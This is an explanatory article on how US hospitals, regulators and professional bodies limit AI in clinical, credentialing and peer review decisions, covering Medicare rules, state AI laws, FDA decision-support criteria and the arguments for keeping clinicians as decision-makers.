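# Limits on AI in hospital clinical and credentialing decisions, and peer review of practitioners who rely on AI

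## Who makes clinical and credentialing decisions in a hospital, and what is peer review?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, read scans, draft notes and help with the paperwork of deciding which doctors may practise there. Many hospital policies allow AI to inform a decision about a patient or a practitioner but require a person to make it. A practitioner here is a physician or other licensed professional with clinical privileges, which are the hospital's permission to provide specified kinds of care.

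The limit covers clinical decisions, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a discharge, which belong to the practitioner treating the patient. It also covers decisions about who may practise at the hospital and on what terms. In the United States those pass through committees of doctors before the hospital's board gives the final answer. When someone questions a practitioner's care, colleagues of similar training evaluate it in a process that hospitals call peer review. (The review of journal articles shares the name and nothing else.)

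### The governing body and the medical staff

The governing body and the medical staff share authority over care in a US hospital. The governing body, usually a board of directors, is legally responsible for the hospital's conduct. The medical staff, a self-governing organization of the hospital's practitioners, recommends who may practise there and reviews the care they give. A medical executive committee acts for the medical staff and sends its recommendations to the board.

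Much of this arrangement comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, which pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation". Section 482.12 of title 42, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), requires a hospital's governing body to appoint members of the medical staff after considering the existing members' recommendations. The governing body must also approve the medical staff's bylaws and hold the staff accountable for the quality of care. It must ensure that selection rests on "individual character, competence, training, experience, and judgment", and that privileges never depend solely on a certificate or membership of a specialty society.

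The companion rule, *42 CFR § 482.22* (2020), requires the medical staff to examine the credentials of every eligible candidate, make recommendations to the board and periodically appraise its own members. The staff's bylaws must contain criteria for privileges and a procedure for applying those criteria to individuals. If the staff has an executive committee, most of the committee's members must be doctors of medicine or osteopathy.

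When a hospital buys telemedicine services from a distant hospital, the rule allows it to let its medical staff rely on the distant hospital's credentialing and privileging decisions instead of repeating the work. The distant hospital must take part in Medicare, and the practitioner must hold privileges there and a licence that the patient's state recognises. The receiving hospital must send the distant hospital information about the practitioner's performance, including complaints and any adverse events that result from the service.

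Section 482.12 also requires every Medicare patient to be under the care of a doctor or of another practitioner on a short list, such as a dentist or podiatrist acting within the scope of their licence. A doctor must be on duty or on call at all times. NAMSS, the association of people who process credentials files, describes the general position in *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020): all patient care comes from a practitioner with privileges or follows that practitioner's orders. Software holds no privileges, so under this scheme any contribution an AI system makes to care is made under a practitioner's authority.

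### From application to appointment

The details differ between hospitals. Stanford Health Care's *Medical Staff Bylaws and Rules and Regulations* (2025) are one complete example from a teaching hospital in California.

A cardiologist who wants to practise at the hospital sends a signed application to the chief of staff, who heads the medical staff. She discloses in it past and pending investigations, malpractice claims and settlements, any exclusion from federal health programmes, and any loss of privileges elsewhere, including privileges she gave up to avoid discipline. She authorises a background check and lets the hospital question colleagues at her earlier hospitals. She bears the burden of producing complete and accurate information, and if the file contains a misrepresentation or an omission, the hospital treats the application as withdrawn.

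The hospital next verifies the practitioner's credentials, mainly through primary source verification, which means confirming a credential with the body that issued it, such as the licensing board, rather than relying on a copy. The *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*, which Congress passed to encourage peer review, also requires the hospital to request any federal reports on the practitioner at the time of application and every two years afterwards. These reports, now held by the National Practitioner Data Bank, cover malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. If a hospital does not request them, the law presumes in a later malpractice case that it knew what they contained.

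Stanford Health Care may use an outside verification service for documentation, but its bylaws limit that service to collecting "verified, objective data". The medical staff and the board still evaluate the applicant. This distinction between gathering facts and weighing them long predates current AI tools, and it is the natural starting point for deciding what AI may do in committee work.

The chief of the clinical service reports on the cardiologist, and the credentials committee then examines the whole file. The committee writes to the medical executive committee, saying whether she should join the medical staff, which privileges she should have, and why. The executive committee can investigate further before it recommends that the board appoint her with everything she asked for, appoint her with only some of the privileges, or refuse her. If the recommendation goes against her in whole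 or in part, she may request a hearing, and the board takes no final action until she has used or waived that right.

The board may adopt the executive committee's decision or send the matter back. It must consider the committee's recommendation and may not act arbitrarily. A successful applicant starts with provisional privileges, and her appointment runs for two years. At renewal, the clinical service reviews her performance, including the results of peer review.

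People in hospitals often use "credentialing" loosely for this whole sequence, which has three separate parts. Credentialing itself means collecting and verifying the applicant's licence, training, experience and record. Privileging decides which procedures and kinds of care she may provide. Appointment makes her a member of the medical staff, bound by its bylaws. Appointment and privileging are separate decisions. The board may appoint the cardiologist but refuse her one procedure, and Stanford Health Care can grant a visiting specialist temporary privileges for up to three patients a year without any application for membership. Privileging requires the most judgement of the three because the medical staff must go beyond checking facts, such as whether a licence is valid, and weigh clinical results and colleagues' opinions of the applicant's skill, communication and clinical judgement.

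### From a questioned case to a finding

Peer review of a single case follows a different route, which Stanford Health Care's *Peer Review and Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE) Policy for Medical Staff* (2025) describes in detail. If a patient dies unexpectedly after a routine operation, the case may reach reviewers through an incident report, a complaint from the family, a worried colleague, a regulator or the hospital's risk managers. It may also reach them because it matches an indicator, a type of event the department has decided to examine whenever it occurs.

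A member of the quality staff screens cases that match an indicator. The chair of the department's review committee and a second member then look at those that qualify. The committee hides identities at first to limit bias. The other members receive a list of the cases the screeners set aside, with brief reasons, and a majority can have any of them reviewed.

The committee assigns a selected case to one of its members, who reads the medical record and presents the case. If the committee wants the practitioner's account, it invites them to attend or respond in writing. It then classifies what contributed to the event. Some categories cover people and teams, such as competency, communication and critical thinking. Others cover the hospital's systems, including "technology and environment", so a committee can already attribute part of an event to a tool the practitioner was using. The committee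 decides by simple majority. It can close the case, refer a system problem to a patient safety committee, recommend coaching or ask for a closer evaluation of the practitioner. The practitioner receives the outcome in writing and may appeal. The target for completing a routine case is 120 days from referral.

UCSD Health's *Medical Staff Peer Review* (2025), the policy of the University of California's hospitals in San Diego, follows the same basic process with tighter deadlines. Routine cases should finish within 30 days after quality staff review the chart, and complex cases within 90. After 120 days, the committee chair must explain the delay to the president of the medical staff. Appeals go to a separate, hospital-wide committee.

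The two hospitals also differ on who counts as a peer. Stanford Health Care defines a peer as someone whose competencies equal or exceed those of the practitioner under review, while UCSD Health asks for someone with expertise in the particular issue, who may come from another specialty. Both can bring in an outside reviewer when nobody on staff has the necessary expertise.

Most of the processes described so far aim at improvement, while discipline follows a separate procedure. At Stanford Health Care, someone must ask the chief of staff in writing for an investigation and cite specific conduct. The medical executive committee decides whether to open one and may appoint at least three members of the medical staff to investigate. The committee can then take no action, issue a warning letter, impose probation, or go as far as ending privileges or membership. The more serious measures give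 the practitioner a right to a hearing. If a patient's life or anyone's safety is in immediate danger, the chief of staff and certain other leaders can suspend privileges at once, before the hearing. The board can step in if the committee's failure to act goes against the weight of the evidence.

### Ongoing and focused review

Hospitals routinely monitor performance data for everyone who holds privileges, whether or not a bad case has occurred. This ongoing review is formally called ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE). The data might include complication rates, mortality and the findings of earlier case reviews. UCSD Health groups its measures under six general competencies: patient care, medical knowledge, communication, professionalism, learning from one's own practice, and working within the wider system of care.

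Focused review, or focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE), is a time-limited evaluation of one practitioner's competence. It is routine for practitioners new to the hospital and for established practitioners who obtain a new privilege. A worrying pattern in the ongoing data or a single serious event can also trigger it. The evaluators may watch the practitioner at work, read charts, interview colleagues or use simulation. Stanford Health Care treats a focused review that starts from a concern as an investigation for federal reporting purposes, so it has legal consequences that a newcomer's routine review does not.

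### Immunity, reporting and confidentiality

Doctors who judge a colleague may be judging a competitor, and the colleague may sue. When Congress passed the 1986 Act it found that the threat of damages, including triple damages under antitrust law, was discouraging physicians from taking part in peer review. The Act therefore shields a hospital and its reviewers from damages if they take a "professional review action", broadly a decision about a physician's privileges that turns on competence or conduct, under four conditions:

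1. They reasonably believed that the action would further the quality of health care.
2. They first made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.
3. They gave the physician adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances.
4. They reasonably believed that the facts they then knew warranted the action.

Courts presume that a hospital met all four conditions, and the physician must rebut that presumption by a preponderance of the evidence (show that it is more likely wrong than right). Congress also described a hearing that will always satisfy the third condition. The physician gets the reasons for the proposed action and at least 30 days to request a hearing. The people who hear the case cannot be in direct economic competition with the physician, who may bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and receive a written decision that states its basis. The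 immunity does not bar civil rights claims, suits by the government or a patient's malpractice claim. It covers only actions against physicians and dentists, so other law governs the review of nurses and other professionals.

In exchange, hospitals must report certain actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). Its official guidance, *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, requires a hospital to report a professional review action that adversely affects a physician's or dentist's privileges for more than 30 days. The hospital must also report a physician or dentist who surrenders privileges in return for not being investigated, or while under investigation for possible incompetence or misconduct, even if the practitioner didn't know about the investigation. An emergency suspension must be reported once it lasts more than 30 days, even if it isn't final.

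Whether a hospital must report a measure depends more on its effect on the practitioner than on its name. For example, it must report a requirement, lasting more than 30 days, that a surgeon operate only when a supervising colleague (a "proctor") is present or approves. It need not report supervision in which the proctor only reads the charts afterwards, routine supervision of a newcomer, or the automatic loss of privileges when a board certificate expires. NPDB regards a formal process that targets one practitioner's competence as an investigation, but not routine review of all practitioners. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years.

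Peer review protection is separate from immunity. It keeps the records of peer review confidential and out of lawsuits, and it comes mainly from state law. Freedman (1999), in *The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*, an account for clinicians by an emergency physician and attorney, noted that state statutes keep the material that peer review generates confidential. In California the main provision is section 1157 of the Evidence Code, and both Californian hospitals tell committees to cite it on their papers. The idea is that colleagues will speak more frankly if a malpractice lawyer cannot read the minutes. At Stanford Health Care, even the practitioner under review has no general right to see the materials about his own practice. The federal Act also has a confidentiality rule, but it covers information reported to the Data Bank.

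### The kinds of AI that matter here

AI has entered this structure mostly through practitioners' own work. In an American Medical Association survey in late 2024, 66 per cent of physicians said they used some form of AI in their practice, up from 38 per cent in 2023. Use may well have grown since. "AI" covers very different tools, and for the question of who decides, it is useful to order them by how much of the decision they leave to the practitioner.

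Prediction scores leave the most for the practitioner to do. These systems use the patient's record to calculate the probability of a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The practitioner still has to examine the patient, work out whether the score makes sense, and choose a treatment.

AI tools that read images are more directly involved in diagnosis. They mark a suspected bleed on a brain scan or move the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, but the radiologist normally still reads the image and signs the report.

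Chatbots and other text generators can propose a diagnosis and treatment plan in finished prose, or condense a long chart into a page. This leaves the practitioner only to accept, correct or reject the text. Correcting a summary can be hard because it doesn't show what was left out.

Note-writing tools listen to a consultation and draft the entry for the medical record, but they need not recommend anything. The practitioner then has to check a document that already looks complete. Once the practitioner signs it, the next clinician and any peer reviewer will treat it as an account of what happened.

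Agents carry out several steps in a row, such as looking up a laboratory result, preparing an order, messaging the patient and booking a follow-up visit. The hospital may require approval at each step or only at the end, or it may set limits in advance and let the agent work within them. In the last case, the agent is autonomous AI, a system whose output takes effect without a practitioner's decision in the individual case.

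This ordering is rough, because how a hospital sets up a tool can matter more than the tool's type. Some image readers already screen for diabetic eye disease and return a result that no clinician has interpreted. If a hospital sets a simple risk score to trigger an order automatically, the score leaves the practitioner less to decide than a chatbot consulted for a second opinion.

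## What do current rules reserve for human staff?

Few binding U.S. rules forbid AI from making clinical decisions. Most require less, such as a clinician's review of AI-written records or a notice to the patient. The broader principle that a clinician must decide comes mainly from hospitals' own policies and from the licensing and privileging rules that place all hospital care under a practitioner's authority.

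A hospital policy can apply that principle in several ways, and the wording matters to anyone who later judges whether a practitioner complied. The table shows five kinds of requirement, applied to a sepsis warning score. The example clauses do not come from any particular hospital.

| Demand | Illustrative clause | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| No decision by AI | The score may not start or stop treatment by itself. | The software triggers an antibiotic order without a clinician. |
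| Human sign-off | A clinician must approve any treatment that the score prompts. | Treatment starts without approval. A hasty approval still complies. |
| Independent verification | A clinician must examine the patient and check the score against other findings. | A clinician approves treatment on the strength of the score alone. |
| Documented reason | A clinician must record why they followed or overrode the score. | The chart shows the decision but no reason for it. |
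| Disclosure | The hospital must tell patients that it uses the score. | Nobody tells the patient, however good the care. |

A vaguer clause, such as "AI supports but does not replace clinical judgement", is hard to enforce. A doctor who accepts every alert after a glance can still say she used her judgement, and a reviewer reading the chart could not easily disprove it.

It is uncertain how many hospitals have adopted any of these clauses. The impression that many have done so rests more on professional advice than on any count. For example, the law firm Baker Donelson, in *AI Governance in Health Care*, calls human review of AI that affects patients a baseline that hospitals should communicate to all their staff, but this is a recommendation to clients, not evidence of what hospitals do. The firm also cites research in which clinicians often failed to notice AI errors, which is a reason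 both to insist on careful review and to doubt that review will be enough.

### Bans on AI making the decision

The Illinois General Assembly's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* contains an unusually direct ban. It prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may generate a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

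The Act allows AI to do supporting work, such as scheduling appointments, processing insurance claims and drafting messages about logistics. AI may also prepare therapy notes and look for trends in anonymised data, although a professional must review that analysis. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces. Companies may not offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through an online AI service, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

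The state's licensing department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation of these limits after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. But the Act applies narrowly inside hospitals. Its definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, but not physicians. On a psychiatric ward, the restrictions on using AI would therefore cover the psychologist but apparently not the psychiatrist.

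California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, places a comparable ban on health insurers. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. AI can help with the review but cannot make the determination. Despite its nickname, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, the law governs only what insurers agree to cover, not whether a hospital doctor may follow a sepsis score.

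### Sign-off and verification

Texas starts from permission. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations on treatment that draw on the patient's record. It sets three conditions:

1. The practitioner must be acting within the scope of their licence, whether or not they use AI.
2. No other state or federal law may restrict or prohibit the particular use.
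3. The practitioner must review all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

The first condition means that using software does not expand anyone's authority. A practitioner whose licence does not allow them to diagnose a medical condition still may not diagnose it with the help of a diagnostic program, even an accurate one.

The third condition is weaker than the version first introduced in the Texas Legislature, which would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through AI to ensure its accuracy. That came close to requiring independent verification, because a doctor would have had to check the sepsis score itself. The enacted duty applies to AI-created records. It clearly covers a visit note drafted by AI, but a doctor who reads a score on a screen and then writes her own note may have no such record to review.

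The Texas law binds individual practitioners as well as institutions. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. After three violations, a regulatory agency can also take disciplinary action, such as suspending or revoking a licence. The national federation of state medical boards has also published a report on how physicians should use AI.

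Federal rules contain a firmer requirement for human checking, though it concerns language and not diagnosis. Section 92.201 of title 45, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, allows hospitals to use machine translation for patients with limited English. A qualified human translator must review the result if any of these applies:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care;
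- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions that explain how to take a blood thinner would meet at least one of those tests. The federal rule also specifies the reviewer's competence, which the Texas law does only indirectly through the practitioner's licence. Competence matters because a doctor who cannot read Vietnamese could sign off a Vietnamese translation without being able to verify it.

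### Documented reasons and disclosure

The Illinois Act, the Texas law, and the federal translation rule do not require clinicians to record why they followed or overrode an AI recommendation. A hospital that wants this information for peer review will have to require it in its own policy.

Disclosure requirements are more common. Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients, even when the use is minor. The law does not specify how they must do so, as the Texas Medical Association notes in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. A hospital might put a general statement in its admission papers, or its doctors might mention each tool as they use it, and patients would learn very different things. A second law from the same session also requires health care providers to disclose AI use, according to the Texas Academy of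 Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

Illinois requires therapy clients to consent to AI use only when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supporting work such as notes. The client must first receive written notice that AI will be used and for what purpose. The client must then consent in writing and can later withdraw that consent. Accepting general terms of use, such as those in a clinic's intake forms, does not count as consent.

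Telling patients about AI is a separate duty from keeping decisions with human staff. A hospital could disclose that software alone had decided something, or it could keep every decision with its doctors and not tell patients that they used AI. Disclosure lets patients ask questions or object, while a sign-off rule is meant to catch errors whether or not the patient knows that AI was involved.

### Rules about governance

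Other rules concern how a hospital chooses and supervises its tools, but do not specify who makes the decision in an individual case. The main binding example is section 92.210, also in the eCFR, which prohibits hospitals from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". It implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money.

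The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines such a tool as any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decision-making, which includes both paper flowcharts and neural networks. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use inputs measuring a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Age is a protected characteristic and an input to many clinical scores, so the duty covers many tools. Section 92.210 requires hospitals to manage these tools, but it does not require a clinician to make or approve the decision. A hospital could let an automated system decide and still comply with the section if it had dealt with the risk of discrimination.

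Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology observed that year that changing policy priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. HHS listed the affected provisions in a Federal Register notice (2026) and confirmed that the others remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so it still binds hospitals even if HHS does not make enforcing it a priority.

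The most prominent guidance written for hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, the largest US accreditor of health care organisations, issued it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* sets out seven elements:

1. Written policies on AI and a structure for overseeing it
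2. Protection of patients' privacy, and openness with them about how the hospital uses AI
3. Secure handling of data, with contractual limits on what outside parties may do with it
4. Regular checks on how well the tools perform
5. Voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems that involve AI
6. A process for finding and reducing each tool's risks and biases
7. Training for the clinicians and staff who use the tools

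A hospital following the guidance would ask the vendor of a sepsis score how it had tested the software and whether it would validate the score on patients like the hospital's own. Someone with suitable technical expertise would lead the hospital's use of AI, and the governing body would receive regular updates. Because the score informs treatment, staff would check its performance more often than a scheduling tool's. If an update made the score less accurate, they would log the problem as a safety event and, where appropriate, share it confidentially with an outside organisation. The doctors and nurses who use the score would receive training in its limitations.

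None of the seven elements reserves a decision for a clinician. The document comes closest in its rationale for reporting safety events, which mentions "the importance of keeping humans in the decision-making process". Its introduction also warns that over-reliance on AI could diminish the role of human judgement. Neither passage adds a requirement, and the seven elements would not prevent a hospital from using an autonomous system that it governed and monitored properly.

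Even the elements leave much for each hospital to decide. CHAI (2025) said in its announcement that each organisation could interpret the recommendations to suit its circumstances. In *Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Release Governance Frameworks* (2025), the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman called the document non-binding and attributed the inconsistency between hospitals partly to a lack of federal or state requirements.

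This flexibility is most obvious in the passage on patients. Hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that the hard questions are about those qualifications. Surgeons do not ask patients to consent to the choice of scalpel, so the need for consent depends on whether AI is different in kind from other tools. If it is, every radiology report might need a disclaimer, and it is unclear how patients would interpret one. According to the commentary, hospitals will probably need substantial new investment to comply, even though much of the work resembles the quality and safety programmes they already run.

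CHAI followed up the guidance with detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026. In *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), it says the playbooks directly informed a new Joint Commission certification. The Joint Commission launched the certification a week later, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The Joint Commission's chief executive, Jonathan Perlin, justified the programme by the speed of AI adoption and said more than 80 per cent of physicians use AI at work.

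Certification is voluntary and open to US hospitals and health systems. Its standards fall under five headings: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation of performance; and transparency, education and training. No heading is specifically about who must make a clinical decision, though a detailed standard under one of them could address it. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or appropriate use cases. Certification is therefore evidence that a hospital has a system for overseeing AI, but it does not show that a doctor checked the output in a particular patient's case.

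### Software regulation and autonomous devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and it uses the clinician's ability to check a recommendation to decide which software needs its oversight. Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four criteria:

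1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

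The criteria are binding because they come from the statute, but the FDA's explanation of them is not binding. According to the transcript in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), published by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that informs or influences a decision but is not intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

Small differences in function can change how the FDA treats software. In one of its examples, a program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program, but will oversee it as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. In another example, software may summarise a radiologist's findings and propose a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise and finalise,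 but software that analyses the image itself remains a device.

A clinician in a hurry has less opportunity to check the basis for a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers both urgency and the level of automation in applying the fourth criterion, and many health care settings could count as time-critical. A warning that a patient will probably develop sepsis within hours could easily be subject to regulation.

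The fourth criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends its software to make possible, so a doctor who never looks at the basis for a recommendation does not violate it. Software that fails the criteria remains a device, and it is legal if its manufacturer meets the device requirements that apply. These can include FDA review before sale. The scheme therefore lets AI take on more of the decision if the product undergoes more scrutiny.

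The European Union also regulates the design of the software, but it makes human oversight a requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it themselves. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by October 2026.

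US device law already allows software to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect this damage. A member of staff in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either reports more than mild disease and advises referral to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and advises screening again in 12 months. The FDA has since cleared similar systems.

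These systems are autonomous only within narrow limits. IDx-DR was authorised to screen for one condition in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. An eye specialist still examines patients with a positive result and decides on treatment. But a patient with a negative result may go home for a year without any clinician having looked at the photographs, which can have serious consequences if the software has missed something. Utah has gone beyond screening with a pilot in which AI handles some prescription renewals.

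A hospital policy that requires a clinician to review every diagnostic output would rule out using these eye systems as the FDA authorised them. Sending each photograph to an ophthalmologist would satisfy the policy but remove much of the reason for buying the software, which is to screen patients where no eye specialist is available. The hospital could instead make an exception for devices that the FDA has authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation, limited to the authorised patients and purpose. It would then have to say who follows up positive results, who handles photographs that the software cannot grade, and who checks that the system keeps performing well on the hospital's own patients.

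## Why reserve clinical decisions for a clinician?

A rule that keeps decisions with clinicians can deprive patients of useful care, such as eye screening in a clinic that has no eye specialist. Its defenders usually give five reasons: the law lets only licensed people practise medicine, someone must answer for the decision, clinicians have information about the patient that the software lacks, patients need a person to explain their treatment, and a second judgement catches mistakes. These reasons do not all support the same rule, because some require only that a person be responsible for the system or available to the patient.

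The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) describes the physician as the "final decision-maker". It requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and to keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. But its preamble allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently while humans remain accountable. A physician cannot review every output in advance if the system is working independently, and the statement does not reconcile the two passages.

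The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, published an ethics paper in August 2026. One of its four positions is that AI should support physicians' independent judgement and not replace it (RheumNow, *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice*, 2026). The ACP allows a narrow exception for autonomous AI, which should be rare, handle only simple, low-risk decisions, and always leave a way to bring in a clinician (epocrates, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care*, 2026).

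### Legal authority

The legal argument has three premises:

1. Only a licensed person may practise medicine.
2. Diagnosing a patient or choosing a treatment is practising medicine.
3. An AI system has no licence.

Software therefore may not diagnose or treat anyone on its own authority. The World Medical Association relies on this argument when it insists that a licensed physician, not just any user, have final authority.

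But legislatures can change the law, and a licence matters to patients only as evidence of a doctor's competence. If an AI system could prove its competence another way, the legal argument would give lawmakers no reason to refuse it permission. Regulators have already made exceptions for eye screening and, in Utah, for some prescription renewals. Even the American Medical Association (AMA) now ties authority to performance in its non-binding framework. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes the framework's principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and can change as the evidence does.

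Defenders can reply that a licence certifies competence and also places the holder under a board that can investigate her and take the licence away. That is an argument about accountability, and it needs a separate defence. A hospital must still obey current law, so the legal argument settles what the hospital may do today, though it does little to settle how carefully a doctor must check the software's output.

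### Accountability

When a decision harms a patient, someone should have to explain it and face consequences if it was careless. Software cannot lose a licence or appear before a peer review committee, so a person must make the decision. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on governing autonomous clinical AI, takes this argument furthest. It proposes that some kinds of decision stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because good performance does not make a system accountable in the way a physician is. The ACP uses the argument too. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) lists among its reasons that AI cannot be accountable to patients.

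The need for someone to answer for a clinical decision is a weak reason to require that a clinician make it. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor a sepsis score whose workings the vendor keeps secret, and the score produces 30 alerts in a shift. She follows a wrong alert and the patient is harmed. Holding her responsible gives the family someone to blame, but she had no way to check the score, so she is accountable in name only. The people who could have prevented the error by testing the software face no consequences, and blaming her may reduce the pressure on the hospital and the vendor to fix the tool.

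One reply is to match responsibility to control. As Kallur describes it, the AMA's framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The World Medical Association also wants liability to be shared and proportional, but says the physician must always have final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. The association's two positions are compatible only if a physician can be professionally responsible for a decision without bearing all the legal liability for it.

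This reply gives up part of the original argument. If the hospital and the vendor can answer for a tool, accountability requires named people with the power to correct it or switch it off, but they need not decide each patient's case. Keeping a clinician in every case does have one practical advantage, which is that a patient usually knows who her doctor is. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes accountability for AI as diffused among the many parties who design, deploy and oversee it. Each of those parties can blame the others.

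### Information about the patient

Software might recommend sending an elderly man home because his blood tests and vital signs are normal again. His doctor might know that his wife, who helps him up the stairs, has just gone into hospital herself, but nobody has recorded this. The information argument, which generalises from such cases, is that the clinician should decide because good decisions depend on facts that the clinician has and the software never receives.

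When the AMA adopted new AI policies, its chief executive, John Whyte, said in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* that patients deserve care guided by a physician who understands their individual needs. According to Psychiatric Times's summary, the ACP similarly says that AI cannot appreciate what an individual patient cares about over time.

Doctors disagree about how much an AI system can learn about a patient, which is partly a factual question. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) presents an exchange between Wachter and two advocates of autonomous AI, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler. Wachter accepts that AI often outperforms doctors when it receives a curated set of facts, but he doubts that it can obtain those facts itself, because patients usually don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed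 much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered that the laypeople in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's case. One of them turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache", a mistake the patient would not have made. They also cited a study of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for physicians. For medication history the figures were 68 and 45 per cent. The patients in that study were actors, but a second study covered 461 real visits. AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who saw the patients and had access to the AI's suggestions.

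These results undermine any general claim that AI cannot take a history. They are weaker evidence that a doctor adds nothing, because a chat collects only what the patient can put into words, and a physician with access to a recommendation may not have read it. The system may also hold information that the doctor lacks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), an earlier ACP position paper, concedes that even the most astute physician could not sift through all the data that patients' digital health applications now produce.

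The strength of the information argument therefore depends on the task. It is strong for deciding whether the man with the stairs can go home, but weak for grading a photograph of the retina, because the image contains nearly everything the task requires.

### Consent and trust

Patients may refuse treatment, but that right means little unless someone can explain the options and answer questions. Those who want a clinician to make the decision give this as a reason. The World Medical Association develops the argument, saying that patients should receive explanations they can understand and be able to dispute an AI recommendation. Where feasible, they should also be able to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment.

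According to Psychiatric Times, the ACP emphasises the relationship between patient and clinician, arguing that AI cannot form a therapeutic alliance, or working trust, with a patient. It cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their care. The survey is poor evidence for reserving the decision for a clinician, because the ACP itself accepts physicians using AI, and the figure does not show whether patients would be more or less comfortable with AI alone.

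Hospitals also often separate the job of explaining a decision from the job of making it. A nurse may go through a treatment plan that an oncologist chose. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, points out that a palliative care doctor or an oncology nurse could console a cancer patient in place of a board-certified oncologist. On this view, software could choose the chemotherapy and a nurse with a good bedside manner could discuss it with the patient.

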